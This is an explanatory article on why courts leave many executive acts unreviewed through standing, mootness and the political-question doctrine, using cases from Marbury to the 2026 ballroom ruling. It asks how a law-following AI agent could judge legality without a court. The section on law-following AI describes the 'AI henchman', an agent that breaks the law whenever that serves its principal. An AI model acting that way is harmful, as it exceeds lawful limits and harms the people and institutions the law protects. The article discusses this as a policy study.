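# Constitutional violations no court will hear: standing, political questions and how an AI could judge legality

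## What must a federal court find before it rules on an executive act?

Federal courts in the United States can declare an act of the President or a government agency unlawful only in a lawsuit they have the power to hear. Many disputes about executive power never become such a lawsuit. Sometimes nobody has suffered the kind of injury that would let them sue. Courts also hold that some constitutional questions are for Congress and the President to decide. In foreign and military affairs, judges often accept the executive's judgment without testing it. As a result, lawyers still dispute the legality of many official acts that no court has settled, including uses of military force that Congress never voted on.

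Executive acts that violate the Constitution but that no court will review are an old problem in constitutional law, and now a practical one for people who design AI systems. Several legal scholars want AI systems that work for government to refuse illegal orders. To do that, a system must be able to tell which orders are illegal. The obvious method is to predict what a court would decide, which doesn't work when no court will rule on the act.

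### Cases and controversies

Article III of the Constitution, which sets up the federal judiciary, limits its power to "Cases" and "Controversies". According to Justia's *Judicial Power and Jurisdiction Cases and Controversies*, a commentary on the constitutional text, the limit was deliberate. At the 1787 convention, James Madison doubted that courts should have a general right to expound the Constitution, and the delegates went ahead on the understanding that judges would hear only cases "of a Judiciary Nature". The delegates also voted down, four times, a plan to seat judges on a council with a veto over legislation. In 1793 President Washington asked the justices for advice on legal questions about American neutrality between England and France, and they declined. Federal courts still issue no advisory opinions, so an official who doubts that a planned act is legal cannot ask the Supreme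 Court for its opinion.

Lawyers call a dispute justiciable if a federal court may decide it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, quoted in the same commentary, defined such a dispute as one that is definite and concrete, sets parties with opposed legal interests against each other, and can end in a decree that gives one of them specific relief. The detailed rules came later. Erwin Chemerinsky points out in a treatise on constitutional law that the Supreme Court created all of the justiciability doctrines and that the constitutional text does not mention them. These doctrines limit what judges may decide without expanding what a President may do.

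FindLaw's *Justiciability Doctrines* lists four: standing, ripeness, mootness and political questions. Deference, secrecy and procedure can leave legality just as undecided, even in a dispute of a kind that courts do hear. In one line each:

- Standing: the plaintiff must have a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.
- Ripeness: the dispute must have developed far enough for a court to decide it.
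- Mootness: the dispute must still be alive when the court decides it.
- Political questions: courts leave some constitutional questions to Congress and the President.
- Deference: the court hears the case but accepts the executive's judgment on a point that it could have examined for itself.
- Secrecy: the government withholds evidence without which the case cannot go on.
- Procedure: the plaintiff has sued in the wrong court, or no law gives the plaintiff a right to sue.

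### Threshold questions and the merits

A federal court first decides whether it has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case, and then turns to the merits, the question of whether the challenged act was lawful. The leading authority for this order is the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*. Kulp (2021), in *Jurisdictional Avoidance*, quotes the Court's reasoning that a court acts "ultra vires", beyond its powers, when it pronounces on the meaning or constitutionality of a law without jurisdiction. Before that decision, lower courts often skipped a hard jurisdictional question when the merits were easy and the plaintiff was going to lose anyway. The Court rejected that practice, though perhaps not all of it. According to Stillman (2016), in *Hypothetical Statutory Jurisdiction and the Limits of Federal Judicial Power*, most lower courts read the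 decision narrowly because they wanted to keep some flexibility. A federal court therefore sometimes rejects a claim on the merits while a doubt about its own jurisdiction remains open.

With those exceptions, a court that finds a barrier at the threshold does not rule on the merits, however plain the answer might seem. The clearest recent example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023). In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to give priority to arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had only recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that the department had no choice because two statutes provide that it "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. They complained that they were paying for the jails, health care and schooling of people whom the department should have detained. The government defended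 the guidelines as an ordinary use of its discretion over enforcement. It also pointed out that the department has never had the means to arrest everyone the statutes cover, and that all five administrations since the statutes took their current form had set priorities.

The trial judge held the guidelines unlawful and struck them down. The Supreme Court reversed on standing alone. Eight of the nine justices thought that the states could not sue, although three of them gave a different reason from the other five. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the five, stressed that "the question of reviewability is different from the question of legality" and took no position on whether the department was obeying the statutes. He added that the decision did not give the executive any general authority to disregard statutes. Anyone who objected to the policy could still turn to Congress, which controls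 the department's money and can investigate it, or to the voters.

The trial judge's finding of illegality thus lost its force, and the Supreme Court made no finding of its own on whether the guidelines were legal. It would therefore be wrong to report either that the Court "upheld" them or that an illegal policy escaped on a technicality. A dismissal for lack of standing does not mean that the act was lawful, because standing, in the formula that Justia's *Substantial Interest* quotes, concerns the party who brings the complaint and not the issues that the party wants decided.

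### The two halves of *Marbury v. Madison*

American lawyers trace the courts' power to judge the other branches to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and they can trace the limits of that power to the same opinion. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, recounts the facts in its short history *Marbury v. Madison* (2020). At the end of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia. Adams signed the commission and the Secretary of State sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Adams left office, and Thomas Jefferson's new administration refused to hand it over. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, the new Secretary of State, to deliver it.

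Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Marbury had a right to the commission, because the appointment was complete once the commission was signed and sealed, and that the law gave him a remedy. But the Supreme Court could not grant that remedy. Congress had passed a statute that let people bring petitions like Marbury's directly to the Supreme Court, and Marshall held that Article III did not allow Congress to widen the Court's jurisdiction in that way. That part of the statute was therefore void. Marshall wrote that it is for judges "to say what the law is", and that they must follow the Constitution when a statute conflicts with it.

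In *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, as printed by the National Archives, Marshall reasoned that the President has certain political powers to use at his own discretion, and answers for their use only to his country and his own conscience. When officers merely carry out that discretion, their acts are "only politically examinable". But if the law assigns an officer a specific duty and someone's individual rights depend on it, a person harmed by a breach of that duty may go to court. Delivering Marbury's commission was such a duty.

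Marshall may have meant that no legal rules bind the President within this political sphere, or that such rules exist but judges will not enforce them. On the first reading, an act within the sphere is lawful. On the second, it could be unlawful even though no court will review it. Because a court would decline to rule in either case, its silence does not show whether the act was lawful.

Jefferson complained that *Marbury v. Madison* should have begun and ended with the Court's lack of jurisdiction. Under the modern rule, he had a point. A court that followed *Steel Co.* would have started with Marshall's third question and dismissed the petition without deciding whether Madison had broken the law.

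### Four ways a challenge can end

Two Supreme Court cases on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the President certain economic powers in a declared emergency, illustrate two of the four possible outcomes. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court held that the act authorized the President to order the transfer of frozen Iranian assets, part of the settlement that freed American hostages in Tehran. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on February 20, 2026, it held that the act does not authorize tariffs, rejecting the government's argument that a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. Three justices dissented. According to the American Society of International Law, the tariffs ran up to 25% on imports from Canada and Mexico and up to 145% on certain Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10% for all trading partners.

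*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the standard example of executive discretion. Death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that the decision whether to enforce belonged to the agency.

| Outcome | Example | What follows about legality |
|---|---|---|
| Held lawful | Transfer of frozen Iranian assets (1981) | The President had the power |
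| Held unlawful | Emergency tariffs (2026) | The statute gave no such power |
| Held to lie within the executive's discretion | Refusal to act against execution drugs (1985) | The law left the choice to the agency |
| Never ruled on | Immigration arrest guidelines (2023) | Nothing |

The line between the last two rows is blurry. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court denied standing partly because the executive has discretion over arrests. It also noted that a court might be able to step in if an agency failed to enforce a statute to such an extent that it abandoned its duties altogether.

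The tariff litigation shows that a dismissal does not settle the law, because the Supreme Court dismissed one challenge to the tariffs and ruled for the challengers in another on the same day. Learning Resources, a toy company, had sued in the federal trial court in Washington. Another group of plaintiffs, led by the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, had sued in the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over suits that arise out of tariff laws. The Washington judge kept the toy company's case, reasoning that a statute that authorizes no tariffs is not a tariff law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Supreme Court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but sent the toy company's suit back with instructions to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*). If the toy company had been the only plaintiff,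 there would have been only the dismissal, which a reader could have mistaken for a ruling that the tariffs were lawful.

A court's refusal to review an act is also different from an official's immunity from prosecution for it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that a President's order to assassinate an electoral rival would be unlawful even if the President were immune from prosecution for giving it.

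### Why an AI agent needs an answer first

That article contains the fullest statement of the proposal that AI systems should obey the law. It concerns AI agents, which act through a computer instead of only producing text. O'Keefe and colleagues use a demanding definition of an agent, a system that can do whatever a human expert can do in front of a screen. A later report by an overlapping group, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describes an agent more loosely as a system that pursues complex goals, makes its own plans and takes actions directly. The principal is the person or body the agent acts for.

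A law-following AI is an agent that serves its principal within the law. It refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The 2025 article contrasts it with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that will break the law whenever doing so serves its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk, and they think the case for law-following AI is strongest where agents exercise government power.

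*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives examples of such power. AI investigators might apply for search warrants and collect the evidence. AI agents at the tax authority might pick the President's opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision. AI agents have no reason to fear the prison, lawsuits or ruined careers that could make a human official hesitate, and immunity doctrines already shield government from much of the liability that might follow. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan conclude that the check has to come before the act, so AI agents, like human public servants, should refuse an illegal order when they receive it and not merely answer for it later.

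Unreviewable acts make this argument stronger. A henchman obeys the law only when breaking it could harm its principal. If no court will ever hear a challenge, one of the main risks to the principal disappears, and the henchman loses much of its reason to comply. An agent designed to follow the law for its own sake would still have a reason to comply, but it would have to work out what the law requires without a judge's help.

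Even when courts rule, they usually rule late. The lower courts that ruled against the emergency tariffs paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the final ruling, which the Congressional Research Service dates to February 20, 2026. An AI agent assessing customs duties in the summer of 2025 would have had to act on every shipment months before that. It could have asked human lawyers, including those of the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. But an agent that stops to ask about every legal question loses most of its usefulness, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, so it must be able to judge for itself whether it has to refuse. The customs agent would at least have had lower-court opinions on the merits to reason from, and a final ruling was coming. An agent told to apply the immigration guidelines after June 2023 would have found an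 opinion in which the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether they were legal.

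## When does nobody have standing to sue?

Texas and Louisiana could show that the immigration guidelines had cost them money, but they still lost their case. Most people who believe that a President is breaking the law have no injury that a court would recognize. If nobody has one, no court can decide whether the President is breaking the law.

### The three-part test

The three requirements of standing (injury, causation and redress) took their modern form in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The injury must be concrete and personal, affect an interest the law protects, and have already happened or be about to happen. Redress means that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably, not just possibly, repair or prevent the harm.

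The case concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before they fund a project that might wipe out a threatened species. In 1986 the Interior Department issued a rule limiting that duty to projects in the United States and at sea. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, believed the statute also covered projects abroad, and sued.

To show injury, the group relied on two members. One had travelled to Egypt and the other to Sri Lanka to see the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Both feared that American-funded projects would destroy the animals, and both hoped to return but could not say when. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that the law protects the wish to see an animal, even if purely aesthetic, but he held that a plan to go back "some day" did not make the harm imminent. Scalia and three other justices also saw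 a problem with redress. Foreign governments were building the projects and American agencies paid only part of the cost, so ordering the agencies to consult might not have saved any animals.

The group lost, and the Court never decided whether the duty to consult applied abroad. Only Justice John Paul Stevens addressed that question, and he thought the duty did not apply.

### Injuries that everyone shares

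A generalized grievance is a complaint that the government is breaking the law in a way that affects the person complaining no more than anyone else. The Supreme Court dismissed two such complaints on the same day in June 1974.

In *United States v. Richardson*, a taxpayer named William Richardson wanted to know what the Central Intelligence Agency spent. The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of "all public Money", but a 1949 statute let the agency keep its spending secret. Richardson argued that the statute was unconstitutional and that he could not vote intelligently without the figures. By five votes to four, the Court held that he could not sue, because every other citizen lacked the same information. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged that if Richardson could not bring the case, perhaps nobody could, but he took this as a sign that the Constitution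 left the matter to Congress and the voters.

*Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* concerned the constitutional clause that bars anyone who holds an "Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress. When the suit began, 130 members of Congress held commissions in the military reserves. A group of reservists who opposed the Vietnam War argued that these members could not judge the executive independently while serving under it. The trial judge agreed that a reserve commission was a forbidden office. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside, holding that the group lacked standing because any loss of congressional independence would affect all citizens equally. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the absence of any other possible plaintiff "is not a reason to find standing".

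A person can have standing even when many others suffered the same harm. Thousands of importers paid the emergency tariffs, and each could sue because each had paid. Richardson's suit failed because his injury was little more than the violation itself. Rules about how government is organized are the hardest to enforce in court because breaking them often does no specific harm to anyone.

Strongly objecting to a policy doesn't give someone standing either. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to loosen restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe the drug, and the agency did not require them to. They argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications, which would violate their consciences and harm their practices. All nine justices held that they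 lacked standing, because federal law already protected doctors from having to take part in abortions and the other injuries were too speculative. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated that plaintiffs do not gain standing just because no one else can sue, and wrote that the doctors could take their objections to the agency, Congress and the voters.

### Legislators and legislatures

In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court closed off most suits by members of Congress over lost legislative power, even though they seem like better plaintiffs because a President who ignores a statute takes power from the people who wrote it. The Line Item Veto Act let the President sign a bill and then cancel individual spending items in it. Four senators and two representatives who had voted against the act sued, saying that it made their votes on spending bills worth less. The act itself allowed any member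 of Congress to challenge it, and the trial judge held it unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court ordered *Raines* dismissed by seven votes to two. The loss of power affected Congress as an institution and all its members equally, and neither chamber had authorized the suit. The Court distinguished an older case from Kansas, in which state senators had enough votes to defeat a measure but officials treated it as passed. The six members in *Raines* had lost a vote, and they could still try to repeal the act or exempt particular bills from it.

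Within months, President Clinton cancelled items that benefited New York City, a group of hospitals and some Idaho potato growers, and they sued. This time the Court reached the merits, and in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) it struck the act down. The act had been just as unconstitutional when the six legislators lost. If Clinton had cancelled only items in which nobody could show a personal stake, the act might have stayed in force much longer.

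A whole chamber has a stronger claim to standing than a few of its members, because the power at stake belongs to the chamber. In 2015 the Supreme Court let Arizona's legislature challenge a ballot measure that had taken away its power to draw election districts, but the justices expressly left open whether Congress could sue a President. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington went further and held that the House of Representatives could sue over money the first Trump administration was spending on a border wall after Congress had refused to appropriate it. The Supreme Court vacated that decision as moot in 2021, after a new administration stopped construction, so the question remains open. Even if a chamber can sue, a majority of its members must want to, which is unlikely when the President's party controls it. Courts have also mostly denied standing under *Raines* to members who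 sued over wars.

### The White House ballroom

The fullest recent example is the White House ballroom. A 1912 statute forbids putting up a structure on federal parkland in the District of Columbia "without express authority of Congress", and the White House stands on such land. On July 31, 2025, the administration announced that it would use private donations to build a 90,000-square-foot ballroom on the site of the East Wing. The National Park Service, which looks after the grounds, concluded in an unpublished assessment that the ballroom would permanently damage the historic landscape. But it found no "significant" impact, partly because it would keep photographs and some of the old building materials. Demolition began in October.

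The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit organization that Congress chartered in 1949, sued in December. The government defended the project on the merits as well as on standing. It relied on two statutes, which judges Millett and Garcia (2026), in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, set out in detail:

- A law on the President's household authorizes Congress to appropriate money for the "alteration" and "improvement" of the Executive Residence. The government argued that this gives the President power to carry out major renovations, including the ballroom.
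- The Park Service's founding statute directs it to manage parks so as to conserve their scenery and historic objects and let people enjoy them. The government argued that this general power includes construction. The Park Service had already built a regional headquarters and a tennis stadium in Washington's parks, the government said, without a specific vote of Congress.

The government also argued that the 1912 statute was aimed at outsiders who build on federal land. It said that, in any case, a general statute should not restrict the President unless Congress makes that clear. At the Supreme Court, the government added that Presidents had long altered the White House grounds without needing or seeking specific approval, according to Roll Call's *White House ballroom construction can proceed, SCOTUS says* (2026).

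The government first told the trial judge, Richard Leon, that the office that runs the President's residence was managing the work and the Park Service was not directing it. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the residence office is probably not an "agency" under that act, so in February 2026 Leon refused to stop construction. The Trust then added a claim that the officials had acted without any legal power. The government responded that the Park Service had its own authority to build the ballroom, which Leon said surprised him. On March 31 he ordered a halt to the work above ground, with exceptions for security.

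On August 7 the appeals court upheld a clarified version of that order by two votes to one. Judges Millett and Garcia read the household law as an instruction from Congress to itself about future budgets, which gives the President no power to build with donated money. They did not see how demolishing the East Wing could count as conserving it. In their view, the Park Service's earlier projects did not establish what the law allowed, because nobody had challenged them in court. The government had also conceded that it needed both statutes, because the donations had gone to the Park Service. Judge Neomi Rao dissented. She thought the power to improve the residence probably covered the ballroom, and that the President's security far outweighed the Trust's interest in the view.

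During the argument, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether any court could stop the ballroom if the law plainly forbade it. He replied that none could on the government's theories, and that it would have been wrong to stop the work even on the first day.

### One woman's view of the White House

An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. The Trust relied on Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who lives on Capitol Hill. She said she walked near the White House about once a month to enjoy it, used it as a reference point in her research, and attended meetings in a historic house across the square. A ballroom that dwarfed the main building would spoil the deliberate modesty she valued in the President's house.

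The dispute was only about injury, one of the three parts of the *Lujan* test. The other two were met because the government was putting up the building that would change the view, and an order to stop would preserve what was left of it. Millett and Garcia compared Hoagland to stargazers and battlefield visitors whom their court had allowed to sue. They wrote that under the government's theory, nobody could object in court if officials tore down the Statue of Liberty. Rao answered that Hoagland was a passerby who disliked a building, and that Congress had given the Trust no role in national parks.

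The government asked the Supreme Court on August 13 to suspend the order. It called the ballroom part of an "integrated military complex" and said construction was 65% complete, according to JURIST's *Trump asks Supreme Court to clear way for White House ballroom* (2026). The solicitor general argued that the project should be left to "the President and the political process" (Fortune, 2026). The Trust replied that the administration was speeding up work to stay ahead of the courts. Chief Justice John Roberts let construction continue from August 21 while the justices considered the request (Supreme Court docket, *No. 26A203*, 2026).

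On August 31, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) that the Trust probably lacked standing. Citing *Richardson*, *Schlesinger* and the mifepristone case, the majority wrote in an unsigned opinion that offense, disagreement and distaste are not injuries. If they were, almost anyone could challenge almost anything the government does. The majority distinguished an earlier case whose plaintiffs had given up fishing and swimming in a polluted river. Hoagland's expertise did not help her either, since standing does not depend on how much a plaintiff cares. The majority also gave weight to statements from intelligence and security officials, including one that the ballroom's height and mass were "crucial" to protect the bunker beneath it.

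They then added: "we do not pass upon the legality of the government's East Wing project."

Roberts, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, did address whether the construction was legal and wrote that it was "likely unlawful". Congress had appropriated $2,475,000 that year for maintaining the residence, and he doubted that this allowed the President to spend hundreds of millions in private donations on replacing the East Wing. On standing, he pointed to *Lujan*, under which a person who wants to look at a crocodile can have standing. A person who wants to look at the White House now cannot, though looking is the main way anyone enjoys a historic building.

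Several commentators sided with Roberts. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) called the dissent correct. The journalist Molly Roberts, in *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision* (2026), found the majority's reasoning circular, because it held that the environmental plaintiffs had suffered more than offense and supported this only by saying that their harm was not merely offense. She conceded that the Court could have drawn a better line, for instance by asking whether the government's act stops plaintiffs from using a place or makes them use it less. That line would explain most of the cases. A swimmer who stays out of a polluted river has changed what she does, and a traveller cannot see a crocodile that has died out, while Hoagland can still walk past the White House and look at it. But the majority did not explicitly adopt this distinction,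 and it fits badly with earlier statements that harm to a purely aesthetic interest is enough for standing.

By the end of August, seven judges had taken the preliminary view that the ballroom was probably unlawful, and one, Rao, that it was probably lawful. The five justices whose votes decided the matter gave no view on the merits. The National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Statement on U.S. Supreme Court Decision* (2026) stressed this, but it also described the dissent as saying that construction "is unlawful", omitting Roberts's qualifier "likely".

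Even the ruling on standing is provisional. The justices suspended Leon's order until they deal with the government's appeal, and said only that the government was likely to win on standing. The administration has since asked them to make the result permanent without further litigation, according to Law360's *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*. Meanwhile, construction continues. PBS's *Supreme Court allows White House to continue construction* cited court documents showing that crews were working 20 hours a day and planned to finish the frame in November 2026 and the whole project in August 2028.

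### The TikTok law and the aircraft from Qatar

Hoagland could at least describe how the government's act would affect her. Two other disputed acts of the second Trump administration have no obvious plaintiff who could do the same.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The next week President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. The statute allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by carrying the app and that the department gave up any claims against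 them. She argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the President's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs. Critics answered that a President's power to set enforcement priorities does not include releasing companies from a valid statute. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it keeps just under 20%. The administration treats this as the sale the law required.

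It is hard to name anyone the pause injured. TikTok, its users and the app stores all gained from it. A citizen who feared that China would collect Americans' data had a generalized grievance, and *Raines* would count against a senator who had voted for the law. A rival platform, or perhaps an investor in one, could claim a real financial injury from advertising lost to an app that should have been unavailable. But that plaintiff would be asking a court to make the government enforce a law against someone else, and the Supreme Court refused such requests from death row prisoners in *Heckler v. Chaney* and from Texas in 2023.

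In May 2025 the Defense Department accepted a Boeing 747 worth about $400 million from Qatar for use as the President's plane. Trump said it would later go to his presidential library. A separate constitutional rule forbids federal officeholders from accepting a present "of any kind whatever" from a foreign state without the consent of Congress, and Congress had not voted on the gift. The administration says that Qatar gave the aircraft to the Defense Department, not to Trump, and that the department may accept gifts. Critics say the planned transfer to the library is a sign that the gift is really for Trump.

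Courts came close to interpreting this clause during Trump's first term, when his hotels took money from foreign governments. More than 200 members of Congress sued, and the appeals court in Washington dismissed their case under *Raines*. An appeals court in New York let a suit by competing hotels and restaurants proceed because they claimed they were losing foreign diplomats' business to Trump's hotels. The Supreme Court ended the litigation as moot after Trump left office in 2021. A donated aircraft takes no customers from anyone, so nobody could sue over it on that ground.

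People have sued for documents about both acts. Tony Tan, a software engineer, obtained Bondi's letters about TikTok under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued for the Justice Department's memorandum on the aircraft. Anyone whose request for a government record is refused has standing to sue, because the refusal is a personal injury. But the court then decides only whether the government must release the record, not whether the gift or the pause was lawful.

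### Congress as the alternative

Scalia gave the best-known defence of these results in a 1983 article, nine years before he wrote *Lujan*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. When an official's failure to follow the law harms everyone equally, the majority can protect itself through elections and Congress. If any citizen could sue, judges would end up supervising the whole executive at the request of whoever most disliked its policies. Congress can refuse money, hold up appointments, investigate and impeach, and if it does none of these things, perhaps it does not object.

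The weakness of this defence is the veto. To stop an act it considers illegal, Congress normally has to pass a bill, which the President can veto. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so thirty-four senators are enough to protect him. In the ballroom dispute, the Trust reads the 1912 statute as requiring a President to persuade a majority of Congress before he builds. If no court will enforce the statute, he can build first, and his opponents need two-thirds to stop him. Congress's control of spending is also of limited use against a project paid for by donors. It is also not clear that Congress's silence should count as consent. Millett and Garcia quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision that the separation of powers does not depend on whether the branch that loses power approves.

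Reformers have looked for ways to create a plaintiff. In 1972 Justice William O. Douglas proposed letting people sue in the name of a threatened river or valley, an idea that Molly Roberts playfully extended to the site of the former East Wing. Congress has tried giving everyone the right to sue, as it did in the Endangered Species Act, but *Lujan* held that it may not turn the public's shared interest in lawful government into a personal right for each citizen. In an article published the same year as the decision, Cass Sunstein suggested that Congress could get around it by offering a cash bounty to successful plaintiffs, who would then have money at stake. Older laws already let private people sue those who defraud the government and keep a share of what they recover. The Supreme Court accepted such suits in 2000, but on the theory that the government hands over part of its own claim for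 damages, and it has no such claim in the case of the ballroom or the aircraft.

Another possibility is an official whose job is to sue. The United States has had one for a narrow purpose since 1974. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can sue when a President withholds money that Congress has ordered spent. A Comptroller General first used this power in 1975 and dropped the suit once the administration released the money. A broader version would face a constitutional dilemma. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated suing to enforce the law as an executive task, which people chosen by Congress may not perform. If the President appoints the official instead, the President may also be able to fire the official for suing.

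That leaves a suit by a chamber of Congress, which needs only a majority vote in that chamber and cannot be vetoed. Some people proposed suing this way over the ballroom if control of Congress changed in the November 2026 elections. Molly Roberts doubted that a suit would make much difference, because the ballroom would probably be built before a court ruled on the merits.

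## Which constitutional questions do courts leave to Congress and the President?

A challenge that fails for lack of standing can succeed when a plaintiff who has standing brings it, as New York City's did after the six legislators lost. Under the political-question doctrine, the obstacle is the issue itself, so even someone the government has plainly injured may get no ruling. Grove (2015) explains in *The Lost History of the Political Question Doctrine* that a judge may be convinced that Congress or the President has violated the Constitution and still have no power to declare it.

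### The six factors of *Baker v. Carr*

The modern doctrine comes from a case that the Supreme Court agreed to decide. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901, and voters in crowded districts argued that their votes counted for less than those of people in emptier ones. Justice Felix Frankfurter feared that a ruling would undermine the Court's own authority, and he circulated a sixty-page memorandum urging his colleagues to stay out. He lost. Justice William Brennan's opinion in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) let the voters sue. It also listed six features of political questions, at least one of which must be present before a court dismisses a case on this ground:

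1. The text of the Constitution assigns the issue to Congress or the President.
2. Judges have no workable legal standard for deciding it.
3. Judges could not decide it without first making a policy choice that is not theirs to make.
4. Judges could not decide it without showing disrespect to another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.
6. The country could face embarrassment if different branches gave different answers to the same question.

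Brennan found none of these in the Tennessee case, partly because no other branch of the federal government had decided the voters' complaint or would decide it.

Fallon observes in *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* that the Supreme Court's recent cases rely almost entirely on the first two factors, although the Court has never formally dropped the other four. Lawyers call the later factors "prudential" because they concern the consequences of a ruling more than the text of the Constitution. According to Szurkowski (2014), lower courts, by contrast, have used the prudential factors more since *Baker*, especially in foreign affairs.

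### Soldiers, a judge and two election maps

Since *Baker*, a majority of the Supreme Court has used the political question doctrine to dismiss only three cases. None concerned foreign affairs (Bradley 2023, *The Political Question Doctrine and International Law*).

*Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973) arose from the shootings at Kent State University in May 1970, when Ohio National Guardsmen killed four students during a protest against the Vietnam War. In the part of their suit that reached the Supreme Court, other students asked for a federal judge to examine the Guard's training, weapons and orders and to keep supervising them. The Court refused. The Constitution makes Congress responsible for organizing, arming and disciplining the militia, with some of the work reserved to the states, and the justices found it hard to think of a field in which judges had less competence. The majority wrote that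 soldiers might still be held accountable in court for specific unlawful acts, and the next year the Court let the families of three of the dead students sue for damages.

Walter Nixon, a federal judge in Mississippi, went to prison for lying to a grand jury but refused to resign. The House impeached him in 1989. The Senate had a committee of twelve senators hear the witnesses and report to the full chamber, which convicted him and removed him from office. Nixon argued that the Constitution tells the Senate to "try" impeachments, and that a trial before a committee is not a trial by the Senate. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that this question was for the Senate to judge. The Constitution gives the Senate the "sole Power to try all Impeachments", and the majority thought the word "try" too imprecise to give judges a standard. Two justices would have reviewed the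 procedure and upheld it. Justice David Souter agreed with the dismissal but suggested that a court might step in if the Senate convicted someone on a coin toss.

*Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) was about partisan gerrymanders, election districts that a party draws to favor itself. Republicans in North Carolina had drawn a congressional map meant to win them ten of thirteen seats, and Democrats in Maryland had drawn one meant to win them seven of eight. Trial courts struck down both. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ordered the cases dismissed because it could find no manageable standard in the federal Constitution for how much partisan advantage is too much. The dissenters replied that the trial courts had already found one and applied it to both parties. Parsons (2020), in *Gerrymandering & Justiciability*, calls the decision hollow and hypocritical. The ruling did not change state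 law, and according to *You've Got (political) Questions?*, the Court itself suggested that state constitutions may contain standards that judges can apply.

*Nixon* and *Rucho* both kept a constitutional question out of court, but in *Nixon*, the impeachment case, the Constitution gave the decision to the Senate. Fallon reads the ruling as making the Senate's view of its own procedure final, even if the Senate was mistaken. The question of whether Walter Nixon's removal was lawful therefore has an authoritative answer, though not from a court. In *Rucho*, the Court pointed to no other body charged with enforcing the voters' constitutional rights. That left the legislators who drew the maps to judge their own work, within limits such as the rule that districts must have equal populations.

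### Ending a treaty with Taiwan

In the best-known foreign-affairs case, no majority adopted the political question doctrine. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing and end its defense treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on a year's notice. Carter's lawyers argued that the President could give that notice alone because he conducts foreign relations. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that a President who needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty cannot end one without any vote. The trial judge agreed with Goldwater, but the appeals court reversed the decision.

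In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling and ordered the suit dismissed. Four justices called the matter a political question, one vote short of a majority. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that view but thought the suit premature, and Justice Thurgood Marshall voted to dismiss without giving reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* (2022). Only Justice Brennan reached the merits, and he would have ruled for Carter.

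Powell thought that courts should wait until Congress as a body had taken a stand against the President, since until then there was no real conflict between the branches to settle. Under this approach, courts would never rule if Congress stayed silent. Driesen (2021) argues in *The Political Remedies Doctrine* that judges often follow this approach while calling it ripeness, standing or political question, although the Supreme Court has never squarely adopted it.

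Nobody has settled whether a President may end a treaty alone. In 2002, 32 members of the House challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an arms-control agreement with Russia. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of standing and as a political question. Presidents can point to a growing number of treaties that their predecessors ended without a vote, but the Supreme Court has never ruled that they were entitled to do so.

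### A passport for a boy born in Jerusalem

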